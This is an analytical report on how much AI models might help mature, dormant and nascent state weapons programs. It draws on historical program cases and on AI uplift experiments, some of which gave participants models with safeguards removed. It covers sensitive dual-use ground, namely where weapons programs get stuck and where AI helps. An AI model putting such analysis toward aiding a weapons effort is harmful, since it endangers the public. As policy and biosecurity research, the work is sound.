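# How much AI adds to mature, dormant and nascent state weapons programs

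## What do "mature", "dormant" and "nascent" mean, and how is AI's added value measured?

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. Chemical weapons use the toxic properties of chemicals. International law bans both. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspection body. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that members declare and destroy their stocks. Several governments have still run secret programs, some after signing these treaties.

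Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI companies, governments and academics have studied whether AI models make such weapons easier to build. Most of that work concerns beginners, meaning a lone attacker or a small group with a little science education. A government, by contrast, has money, laboratories, an army and the power to assign people to a job. What it still lacks depends on how far its program has got, or how long ago the program stopped. A model that answers technical questions well therefore differs in value between a ministry with forty experienced specialists and one that is hiring its first.

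### Three kinds of program

A mature program has experienced staff, working facilities, records and a history of making weapons. A dormant program once operated but has stopped, leaving some people, records or equipment behind. A nascent program is still assembling the staff, facilities and methods it needs, often around dual-use plants, which can serve both peaceful and weapons purposes. Russia is a rough example of a mature program, Syria of a dormant one and North Korea of a nascent one. The examples are rough because outsiders know only part of each program.

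| | Mature | Dormant | Nascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Experienced people at work, with successors in training | Some veterans, ageing or in other jobs | Often able scientists, few of whom have made a weapon |
| Records | Full and in daily use | Partial, and hard to interpret without their writers | Published literature and the program's own early notes |
| Facilities | Working laboratories and plants | Closed or converted sites, perhaps some equipment | Sites under construction, or dual-use ones |
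| Test experience | Years of results, failures included | Old results that nobody has repeated lately | Little or none |
| Delivery systems | In service and matched to the weapon | Perhaps in service, with crews who no longer train for this use | Perhaps a capable missile force, not yet matched to this weapon |

The labels apply to individual programs, so one country can have two labels at once. In the mid-1980s, Iraq was already using chemical weapons against Iranian troops while its biological program was still a small research effort. Skills do not transfer easily between the two, because a chemical plant's engineers and archives are of little use to microbiologists. Delivery systems transfer better, because an army can use the same missiles and trained crews with different warheads, although engineers still have to fit each new weapon to the missiles.

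The boundaries between these categories are also blurry. A program that closed two years ago and whose engineers still live in the same city is nearly mature. After thirty years, it is closer to a nascent program with good records. A program may also run a large factory but never have developed a reliable means of delivery, which is a reason to assess each stage of the work separately.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which drew on a survey, interviews and a workshop with weapons experts, divides the work of a weapons program into five stages. In research, scientists find out what could work and how to make it on a small scale. In acquisition, the program obtains its materials, equipment and buildings. In production, staff move from small quantities to the planned amounts. In weaponization, engineers turn the product into a usable weapon and test it. In delivery, the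 program develops or obtains a reliable way to get the weapon to a target. A state has to manage all five stages, and each requires different people.

### What the written record leaves out

Money and good manuals are not enough to reproduce a manufacturing process, because some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and written instructions do not fully convey. Suppose a company moves production of a vaccine from the plant where it has made it for fifteen years to a new plant abroad. It sends the documentation, including procedures, equipment settings, supplier lists, batch records and notes on past faults. The new staff have the right degrees and follow the instructions exactly, but their first batches fail. At the old plant, an operator could tell from the sound of the filling line that a jam was coming, and someone in purchasing had learned to refuse one supplier's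 stoppers in the damp months. Neither wrote this down, and the operator probably couldn't have. Companies deal with this by sending experienced people to the new site for months and running trial batches until the results are consistent.

Integration is a separate difficulty. In a weapons program, it means making separately developed parts, teams and processes work together as one weapon system. The new vaccine plant can have the same problem. Even if each department does its own job well, the vaccine may reach the filling line faster than the line can take it, or leave in packs that don't fit the refrigerators of the clinics that ordered it, because nobody has yet run the parts together. Secrecy makes integration harder in a weapons program because it keeps apart the people who need to share information.

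AI models are best at working with documentation. They can search, translate and summarize an archive and point out gaps in it. Researchers disagree about how far the models can substitute for tacit knowledge. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI can codify some expert insight and suggest fixes but cannot replace the dexterity and improvisation of experienced technicians. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, that AI can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. They cite a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts.

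The two positions are closer than they look, because o3 only answered questions about procedures on that test and did not carry any out. Some of the knowledge people call tacit is just unwritten, or written where a newcomer would never look, and a model trained on a great deal of text can supply much of it. The rest is manual skill, a trained ear and the habits of a team that has worked together for years. A written test cannot show whether a model conveys that part, so the 94% figure is good evidence about o3's advice but weak evidence about what a new team could then do in the lab.

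### Added value compared with what?

Uplift is the improvement in a person's or group's performance from using AI. Bajema and Zarka use the word only for beginners, and say AI is "raising the ceiling" when it helps skilled users do what they could not do before. Others use "uplift" more broadly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, defines capability uplift as faster work on complex research tasks with less need for human expertise, and says its size may depend on how much the user already knew. The broader meaning is more convenient for discussing state programs, and it includes raising the ceiling as one form of uplift.

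For a weapons program, the more useful measure is marginal value, meaning what the program achieves with AI beyond what it would achieve with its best alternative. That alternative might be textbooks and journals, hired experts, a foreign patron or more time. A chatbot adds little if the patron is willing to send engineers who can teach the same things, but it adds much more if the patron withdraws. If the staff would have solved a problem by themselves in two years, and their government is in no hurry, then AI has saved two years and added nothing else. Bajema and Zarka make a similar point when they ask whether proliferators need better solutions at all, given that engineers solved many of the technical problems decades ago by ordinary means.

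Published studies use a narrower comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines material uplift as the gain over what a user could achieve with other publicly available research or tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants had at most an unfinished degree in the relevant field and produced written plans, which experts graded. One group had only a search engine, one had a model from the start, and one planned with a search engine on the first day and revised with a model on the second. This design distinguishes help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

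That distinction is also useful for states. A nascent program mostly needs help starting from scratch, while a mature one already has a plan that works and could at most use help improving it. The results, however, do not transfer to states. Internet search is a fair baseline for a lone attacker but a poor one for a government, which can hire experts. A model measured against search may therefore look more valuable than it would be to a state. It may also look less valuable, because a state can test a model's suggestions in real laboratories, and the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that well-resourced states with their own data stood to gain the most.

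The choice of baseline also depends on the question. Someone who asks how much AI as a whole adds to a program should compare the program with and without AI. Someone who asks whether it matters that a company restricts its newest model should compare that model with the best one the program could get anyway, and the added value will usually be smaller. OpenAI's safety policy uses something like the first comparison for its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, which measures assistance to novices against the tools available in 2021 (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

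Direct public evidence about states is scarce. Bengio and colleagues note that data on how state actors use AI is often classified, and that researchers who ran realistic weapons studies could breach security laws or treaties. AI companies' danger thresholds mostly don't cover state programs either. Anterola and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They class state programs as beyond the scope of the upper thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI, and find no equivalent threshold at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy was an exception for a while. According to the public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the April 2026 wording that Anterola and colleagues quote gives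 "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example instead. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May.

### Three ways to count the gain

Suppose a program would succeed with probability *p*₀ using its best alternative to AI and with probability *p*₁ using AI. The absolute gain is the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀. The relative gain is the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. The time saved is the difference between the program's finish dates in the two cases. All three measures require a specific definition of success, such as producing a stated quantity of a working weapon by a stated year, because a state seeking its first weapon has a different goal from a state seeking a better one.

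These measures can rank programs differently. If AI raises a nascent program's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the chance triples but gains only two percentage points. A mature program that goes from 80% to 90% gains ten points, but its chance was already too high to triple. A program that is certain to succeed with or without AI gains nothing in probability but may still finish a year earlier.

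A simple model shows where the disagreement between ratio and difference comes from. Anterola and colleagues treat the chance of a successful attack as a product: the chance of getting through the first phase, times the chance of getting through the next given success so far, and so on to the end. Applied to the five stages of a weapons program, this gives

*P* = *p*(research) × *p*(acquisition) × *p*(production) × *p*(weaponization) × *p*(delivery).

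If AI doubles the first factor and leaves the others unchanged, *P* doubles, however strong or weak the rest of the program is. The absolute gain is the improvement in the research stage multiplied by the other four factors, so each weak later stage shrinks it. AI can therefore double a program's chances of success even when the program is still almost certain to fail.

The model oversimplifies real programs in at least one way. A state that fails at a stage can usually try again, unlike an attacker with a single chance, so for a patient government a low probability of success often means a long delay. Time saved is therefore more informative for states than the literature on lone attackers suggests, provided it is measured all the way to the finished weapon. Hours saved on a single task count only if the task is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines how soon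 a project can finish. No one has good numbers to put into the formula, either. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a quantitative threshold for biological risk and found too little public evidence to support one.

The absolute gain matters most to a government deciding how worried to be, because it measures how much the chance of a weapon has risen. The time saved affects how much warning other states get. The relative gain is the easiest of the three to estimate from experiments and the easiest to make sound alarming.

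### Models that a state can run by itself

The frontier is the set of the best AI models at a given time. A sub-frontier model is any weaker model, open or closed. An open-weight model has parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output) that anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. A closed model's developer keeps the parameters private and gives users access through its own service. Many sub-frontier models are closed, including last year's flagships.

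Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on a general index of capability. By the same calculation, the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag varies by field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

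Because the lag is that short, "sub-frontier" models can still be capable. The o3 model that did so well on the virology test came out in April 2025, and by Raschka's measure the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are well ahead of the best models from that spring. Studies of older frontier models may therefore understate the capabilities of the models a state can now download.

A state might choose such a model even if it could open an account with a better one, because the developer of a hosted model can see misuse and act on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking campaign against Ukrainian and other European targets by an operator whose methods and choice of targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The company disrupted the activity, and says that in such cases it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. A government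 that denies having a banned weapons program would have far more to lose from such exposure than spies do. Bengio and colleagues, writing about cyberattacks, note that open-weight models let attackers move their AI use entirely offline, beyond anyone's oversight. A weapons laboratory could do the same, and a foreign company could not withdraw a model that the state already holds.

A private model is weaker, and some programs can work around that better than others. Bajema and Zarka stress that users need real expertise to tell a model's sound answers from its plausible errors, so experienced staff lose less by using a weaker model. A state can also train a private model further on secret records without showing them to anyone. That requires an archive of records, carefully prepared data, and AI specialists, who seldom work in the same institutions as weapons scientists. A mature program has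 decades of its own results to use, while a nascent one may have little to add to what the model's developers had already collected from the internet.

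## What held past state programs back?

Decades of records help a weapons program only if someone can still use them to make a working product. Governments had trouble with that step and several others long before AI models existed, and those difficulties are the best guide to which gaps a model might fill.

The fullest account of why biological programs go badly is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University. It finds that these programs were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent. Living organisms react to small changes in handling, so staff depend heavily on specialized knowledge, and the book treats lack of access to that knowledge as the greatest barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had already argued in a 2012 article that a program can gather the right information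 and experts and still fail, because success also depends on how managers organize the work. If that is right, a rich state cannot solve the problem by hiring experts alone.

Her evidence includes interviews with former US and Soviet weapons scientists. The chair of a scholars' roundtable at ISSF, a forum on international security, singled out these interviews as a particular strength of the book. They call for some caution, though, because people who spent a career acquiring a skill tend to believe it is indispensable.

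### Which programs left a record

Another explanation for the poor results is that most governments did not want biological weapons very much. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries that have organized biological weapons programs since 1900, with no more than ten active at once. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The major exception was the Soviet program, which had tens of thousands of employees and lasted more than six decades. Cross and Carus think states lost interest mainly because the weapons had little military use. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a program stalled for lack of interest or lack of skill, so the low success rate is weaker evidence that the work is difficult than it first seems.

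The record is also lopsided. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt ever disclosed a biological capability while they still had it. Outsiders learned about other programs mostly after a defeat, a defection or a change of regime, and until then intelligence agencies often guessed wrong. During the Second World War, the Allies overestimated Germany's program and seem to have had no idea how large Japan's was. Late in the Cold War, US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet program.

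The five cases below share this bias. Each became known through inspectors, auditors, police or former insiders, usually because the program had collapsed or something had gone wrong. A state that quietly solved the same problems would be missing from the list. The cases can therefore show which obstacles are real and roughly how long they lasted, but not how often programs fail.

Two of the five cases are nuclear, because nuclear programs have left better records. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* covers challenges specific to biological programs. Metals and machines behave more predictably than microbes, so written instructions should be more useful in a nuclear plant. If they are not enough there, a biological program should have at least as much trouble.

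### Stepnogorsk: a working process in a new plant

In 1979 an accident at an army biological plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government then built a plant at Stepnogorsk, a closed town in northern Kazakhstan, that could take over production in a war. The plant belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that concealed much of the Soviet program. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, a defense ministry directorate supervised Biopreparat's sites, and the military and civilian systems shared some technologies and personnel.

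That sharing was important because Stepnogorsk had nearly everything else, including money, new buildings and the army's documentation for a process that already worked in Sverdlovsk. Its new staff lacked experience making this product. The documents described the steps and the expected result, which was enough to begin but not to succeed. Specialists from the army's plant came to work beside the staff, and together they adapted the procedures to different equipment by trial and error. Kanatjan Alibekov, who became director in 1983 and later published a memoir in the United States as Ken Alibek, dates the successful final trials to 1987. The move therefore took about four years, with the people who had developed the original process available for questions.

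NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that in general a militarily useful biological weapon takes the tacit knowledge of former weapons staff as well as money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. The study was about "brain drain", the fear in the 1990s that unemployed Soviet scientists would sell their services abroad. If that conclusion is right, a group of former colleagues who emigrated together was more dangerous than one scientist who left with documents.

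The relearning itself probably took less than four years, because builders were still finishing the site in the early years and Alibekov's team was trying to improve the product as well as copy it. The circumstances were also unusually favorable. Moscow could order experienced people to move to the steppe, and the site had its own research, production and testing departments, so news of a fault in one could reach the others quickly. Few governments could arrange all that. A program that received only the paperwork, even with a language model trained on it, would have lacked what the visitors from Sverdlovsk knew.

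### Iraq: a factory before a weapon

Iraq's first biological effort began in 1974 and ended four years later, when the government closed the institute running it amid accusations of fraud. Work resumed in 1985 with a small team under Rihab Taha, a biologist with a British doctorate. By 1989 the team was producing at a dedicated plant, Al Hakam. Iraq later declared to UN inspectors that it had produced close to 30,000 litres in total.

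Iraq's program suggests that tacit knowledge doesn't stop all newcomers. Taha's group had no veterans of an earlier successful program and no Soviet-style flow of visiting specialists, yet it went from a restart to volume production in about four years, roughly the time Stepnogorsk needed with both. This is partly because Iraq settled for a much simpler product than the Soviet plant was trying to make. Still, a determined state with good graduates and foreign suppliers did get through the production stage.

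Iraq then had a great deal of material but no good way to use it. The team had held a few field trials since 1988, but weapons engineers had given the program little attention. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and a war with the United States became likely, the leadership wanted weapons at once. By the end of the year, engineers had filled about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads of types the chemical program already used. In January 1991 Iraq sent them to airfields and hiding places. No flight test of a biological missile warhead is on record. Raymond Zilinskas, a biologist and former UN inspector, later judged the weapons crude and inefficient, and other analysts mostly agreed.

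The chemical program saved the biologists years by supplying casings, missiles and crews. But it had no test results for a biological payload, and the engineers had about four months in which they could have produced them.

It is hard to say how much of the lag came from inability, because nobody at the top had asked urgently for finished weapons before August 1990. Under pressure, the engineers showed that a state willing to accept poor weapons can field some within months. Reliable weapons would have taken longer, because each round of trials uncovers faults that engineers have to correct before the next. Iraq never reached that stage. It lost the war, said it had destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991, and hid the purpose of Al Hakam from inspectors until 1995. The inspectors had the plant demolished a year later.

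More scientific advice in 1989 would have done little to solve these problems. The biologists were already producing more than the army could use, and the people responsible for the slow work had barely started it.

### Libya: equipment and drawings without engineers

In the 1990s Libya tried to buy a nuclear weapons program from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had built Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. The network began supplying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 1997, starting with 20 complete units and parts for about 200 more. Libya ordered 10,000 of a later model in 2000. Around the end of 2001 it also received documents on the design of a nuclear weapon. Estimates of what Libya paid reach $100 million or more.

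Few weapons programs have had as much written help as Libya's. Its engineers got a single centrifuge running in 2000, and by the spring of 2002 they had connected only small groups of centrifuges, which they soon packed up and moved for fear of discovery. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the program after Libya renounced it in December 2003, Libyan officials said they'd had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon documents and would have needed to go back to the supplier.

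The network was partly to blame. Many of the parts for the later model arrived without essential components, and in October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying thousands more. Even first-rate engineers could not have run incomplete machines. The outcome of the purchase therefore reflects shortages of both people and parts.

Comparing Libya with the network's other customers helps to separate them. Iran began buying from the same suppliers in 1987. It received drawings and used parts of doubtful quality, and did not enrich uranium in a sizable group of linked machines until 2006. But Iran had far more engineers than Libya, put them to work on the faults, and learned to make the components itself. Pakistan had gone further still with related designs. Its program had a large organization and a director who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company. Iran and Pakistan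 both built a working industry from the same family of drawings, while Libya's equipment sat in crates in a warehouse.

That makes Libya the clearest of the five cases of failed integration. Its government had bought a product to avoid building an organization, but it needed one to install the product, find the faults and decide which supplier to blame for them. It never solved this problem in the about eight years that the effort lasted. In early 2004 the United States flew the documents and the most sensitive equipment out of the country.

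### Fogbank: a mature program that had to relearn

A country can also lose a capability while its weapons program is still running. Fogbank is the code name of a material in some US nuclear warheads. Its composition and function are classified, but the history of its manufacture is public, largely because of *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The program needed a new supply of Fogbank, a warhead material that the agency's plants had last made for an earlier program. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and contractors had dismantled the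 production plant, leaving only a pilot plant for small test quantities.

The NNSA knew all this, so it planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practice in the pilot plant, and the laboratories would consider an easier substitute. But the new plant, the first manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules that the warhead's program manager had no authority to settle. Money for the pilot plant ran out in 2003 because other warheads had priority, and only some of the planned work resumed in 2004. Officials dropped the substitute early on, partly because they were confident they could make the original material again. An internal review of an earlier warhead program had already warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

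In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An urgent effort gave Fogbank priority over other work at the laboratories and plants, but the first refurbished warhead was not finished until September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

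In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said it had faced the difficulties normal for any complex new production line, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made them worse. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. In another commentary, the Center objected to press claims that the delay proved expertise had eroded, since GAO had mainly criticized management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* went further, arguing that the laboratories had only needed to put some emphasis on production.

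The dates partly support the critics. The plant opened around the spring of 2006, and by the agency's account successful production began in the spring of 2008. Relearning therefore took about two years, as the planners had allowed. GAO notes that the plant's late opening matches the program's delay almost exactly. Better managers could therefore have kept the warhead on schedule.

However, they would still have needed the two years and a new plant. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the recovery, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), also shows why the recipe alone did not work. The original process had succeeded partly because of a factor whose importance its operators had not recognized, so they had no reason to record or control it. Chemists found the cause by comparing old and new material in the laboratory. Neither searching the archive nor interviewing retired workers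 would have revealed it, which makes this a harder form of the tacit-knowledge problem than a trick that a worker knew but never wrote down.

In 2000 the laboratory's computer models could not establish that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, but by 2007 they had improved enough to give officials more confidence in it. When the NNSA scheduled another refurbishment, of the B61 bomb, it assumed it could get a component right through modeling and confirm it with a single physical test. Some tests failed, but the NNSA went ahead with full production even though outside reviewers recommended a delay. The agency still needed physical tests despite having good models and decades of data from real explosions.

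The plutonium cores of US warheads show how useful good records can be. Staff at the now-closed Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made thousands of these cores and documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that the documents still help its engineers make better decisions. Another Los Alamos article describes a searchable index of the archive that is already saving money but will take several years to complete. AI can speed up this kind of indexing, but Fogbank had few records to index.

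### Aum Shinrikyo: secrecy and bad management

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is a useful comparison because it had some of the advantages of a state. It had a great deal of money, scientists among its tens of thousands of followers, and property where the police seldom looked. From 1990 it tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological program the most extensive by any known non-state group. Every biological attack failed, but its chemical weapons killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Mass arrests then ended both programs.

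Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and a team of researchers interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) describes secrecy and hierarchy as serious handicaps. The leader, Shoko Asahara, gave important jobs to people he trusted, and few others knew enough about the work to correct them. Aum's scientists also could not consult specialists down the corridor or at another university, as scientists normally can, without exposing the project.

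People have long cited Aum to argue that the danger is smaller than officials believe. Bergen (2026) suggests that, after the attacks of September 2001, US leaders who knew the history of such groups might have been more skeptical that al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack with weapons of mass destruction. Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich challenged that use of the case in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* in November 2026. According to a Russian summary of their article in Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* (2026), they argue that Aum never had the experts it needed. Seiichi Endo, the head of the biological program, had studied veterinary medicine and left a graduate course in virology unfinished, but the group worked mostly on bacteria and toxins. He gave key jobs to members with no biological training. When a commercial supplier quoted a two-month wait for one piece of equipment,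 Asahara ordered his followers to build it themselves, and it broke down repeatedly. Rivalry between members also led them to put projects into use before checking them properly.

Marshall and Juelich conclude that AI might remove both the gaps in expertise and some of the organizational obstacles, so Aum's failure is poor evidence about future groups. Their case on expertise is good, and Aum's chemical program supports it. Aum's chemical and biological programs had the same leader, secrecy and money, but a chemist with graduate training ran the chemical work, and it produced weapons that killed people. The comparison is imperfect because the biological task was probably harder, but it suggests that having the wrong specialists hurt the biological program more than bad management did.

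The argument is weaker on organization. Aum Shinrikyo's chemical program had relevant experts and still spent heavily on a large factory that never worked as planned. A better adviser might have told Asahara to wait two months for the equipment, but any engineer could have told him that, and an engineer in his kind of organization would have hesitated to do so. Ovchinsky also relays an example from al-Qaeda, which recruited a microbiologist hoping for a quick, cheap program. The microbiologist complained about the shortage of staff, money and time, and was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself.

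States can avoid Aum's worst problem by appointing people with the right training, but they can still have its other problems. Secrecy keeps specialists apart in government laboratories too, and a dictator's officials may find it as dangerous to report a failure as Asahara's followers did. States also have more time. Aum was willing to keep trying, and Bleek finds in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the group and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. But the police stopped it after about five years. A government that controls the police can continue for much longer and learn from some of its mistakes.

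### The five cases compared

Missing documents were a main obstacle in only one of the five programs, the American one, where the missing instructions had never existed. The other four had written guidance or managed without a complete set, and other problems held them back.

| Case | Staff | Documentation | Integration | Production | Testing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepnogorsk, 1983–87 | New team, with specialists from the army's plant | Detailed, but not enough alone | Research, production and testing on one site | Main obstacle, for up to four years | Trials succeeded by 1987 | Left to the armed forces |
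| Iraq, 1985–91 | Small but able team | Published science and its own notes | Late and rushed | Large volumes from 1989 | Few trials | Main obstacle, with munitions borrowed from the chemical program |
| Libya, 1990s–2003 | Too few engineers | Weapon drawings that nobody could assess | Main obstacle, never solved | Never began | Single machines and small groups | Never reached |
| Fogbank, 2000–08 | Almost all the experts gone | Few records, with one crucial factor unknown | Plant and warhead under separate managers | Main obstacle, for about two years after the plant opened | Old test record for the original material, little for a substitute | Missiles already in service |
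| Aum Shinrikyo's biological program, 1990–95 | Wrong specialties | Not the main obstacle | Secrecy and rivalry kept people apart | Repeated failures | Little checking before use | Homemade equipment that broke down |

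## Who gains more from AI help, beginners or experts?

Libya had too few engineers to assess the drawings it had bought, and Aum Shinrikyo put the wrong specialists in charge of its biological program. Both would have benefited from a model that could stand in for the experts they lacked. Iran already had the engineers, so it would have gained more than Libya or Aum Shinrikyo from a model that only makes good engineers faster.

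Researchers disagree about whether AI substitutes for expertise or complements it. A phone's map is a substitute because it helps a visitor a lot and a taxi driver who has memorized the streets very little. A spreadsheet is a complement because it helps an accountant much more than someone who can't read a balance sheet. If AI is mainly a substitute, the weakest weapons programs gain most and start to catch up, but if it is mainly a complement, the strong ones pull further ahead.

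Harvard's Belfer Center leans towards the view that AI substitutes for expertise, at least in the near term. It sees lower barriers for inexperienced people as the most immediate risk, because models can help them search the literature, work through protocols and replace knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

### What weapons experts expect

Bajema and Zarka take the opposite view. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, sponsored their year-long study. They used a literature review and preliminary interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions. Respondents answered only the parts they knew about, so most core questions received 29 to 53 answers on biological weapons, 17 to 34 on chemical and 20 to 42 on nuclear. Experts from government, universities and industry then discussed the findings at a workshop and sketched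 scenarios for the next few years.

The study describes AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The experts expected states with strong technical staff to gain most, partly because these states can build custom models on classified data. Weaker states and non-state groups would mainly get faster access to open information. Many interviewees added that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't put the answers into practice.

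The study's appendix is less clear-cut. On biological weapons, it rates uplift highest for "mid-level" actors, meaning scientists who lack weaponization knowledge, and for state programs designing new agents. On chemical weapons, it rates uplift higher for people with some background in chemistry. On nuclear weapons, it suggests that AI could matter more to countries newly pursuing a bomb than to established powers, which have already optimized their designs. On this account, competent scientists who are new to weapons gain the most. They include many people in nascent programs, and they can use advice that a complete beginner couldn't follow and a veteran mostly wouldn't need.

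All these findings are opinions. The survey relied on people who advise governments because so little data existed, and most respondents came from the United States and its allies. They know the weapons well but, like the veterans whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, may overrate their own skills. The survey also predates the models of 2026. Experiments can test some of what the respondents said.

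### Tests on paper and on screen

The best evidence for substitution comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested biology novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer tasks of up to 13 hours. Novices working with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those working without it had the ordinary internet.

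AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, which is higher than the ratio of the two accuracies. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, experts 33% and assisted novices 25%. On tasks like these, novices' own judgment lowered their scores, and those who deferred more to the model tended to do better, so the model was almost entirely a substitute for the novice's skill.

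The result was different in a long virology design exercise where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. The assisted group scored 53% and the controls 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need for the search that the models had been helping with. A missing section of the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret. If the explanation is right, much of the models' value lay in finding the right document, and a program that already has it would gain less.

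*ABC-Bench* (2026) tested models on their own, rather than as aids to novices, on tasks that require both biology and software skills. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a laboratory check, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot carried out successfully. The model replaced a programmer, but the work still required a robot and a stocked laboratory. AI that substitutes for people can therefore be most useful to those with the best equipment.

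Anthropic has run trials closer to the actual concern, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had eight to ten people, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

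### Tests in a laboratory

Three trials have tested beginners on hands-on laboratory work. The smallest was a 2024 pilot at Anthropic, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well.

The second took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and had them attempt a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five with the internet alone. The gap is only two people, and staff helped participants who got stuck, so the result is suggestive at most,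 and the team's observations are more useful. While designing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

The third trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is by far the largest. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled a virology workflow. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

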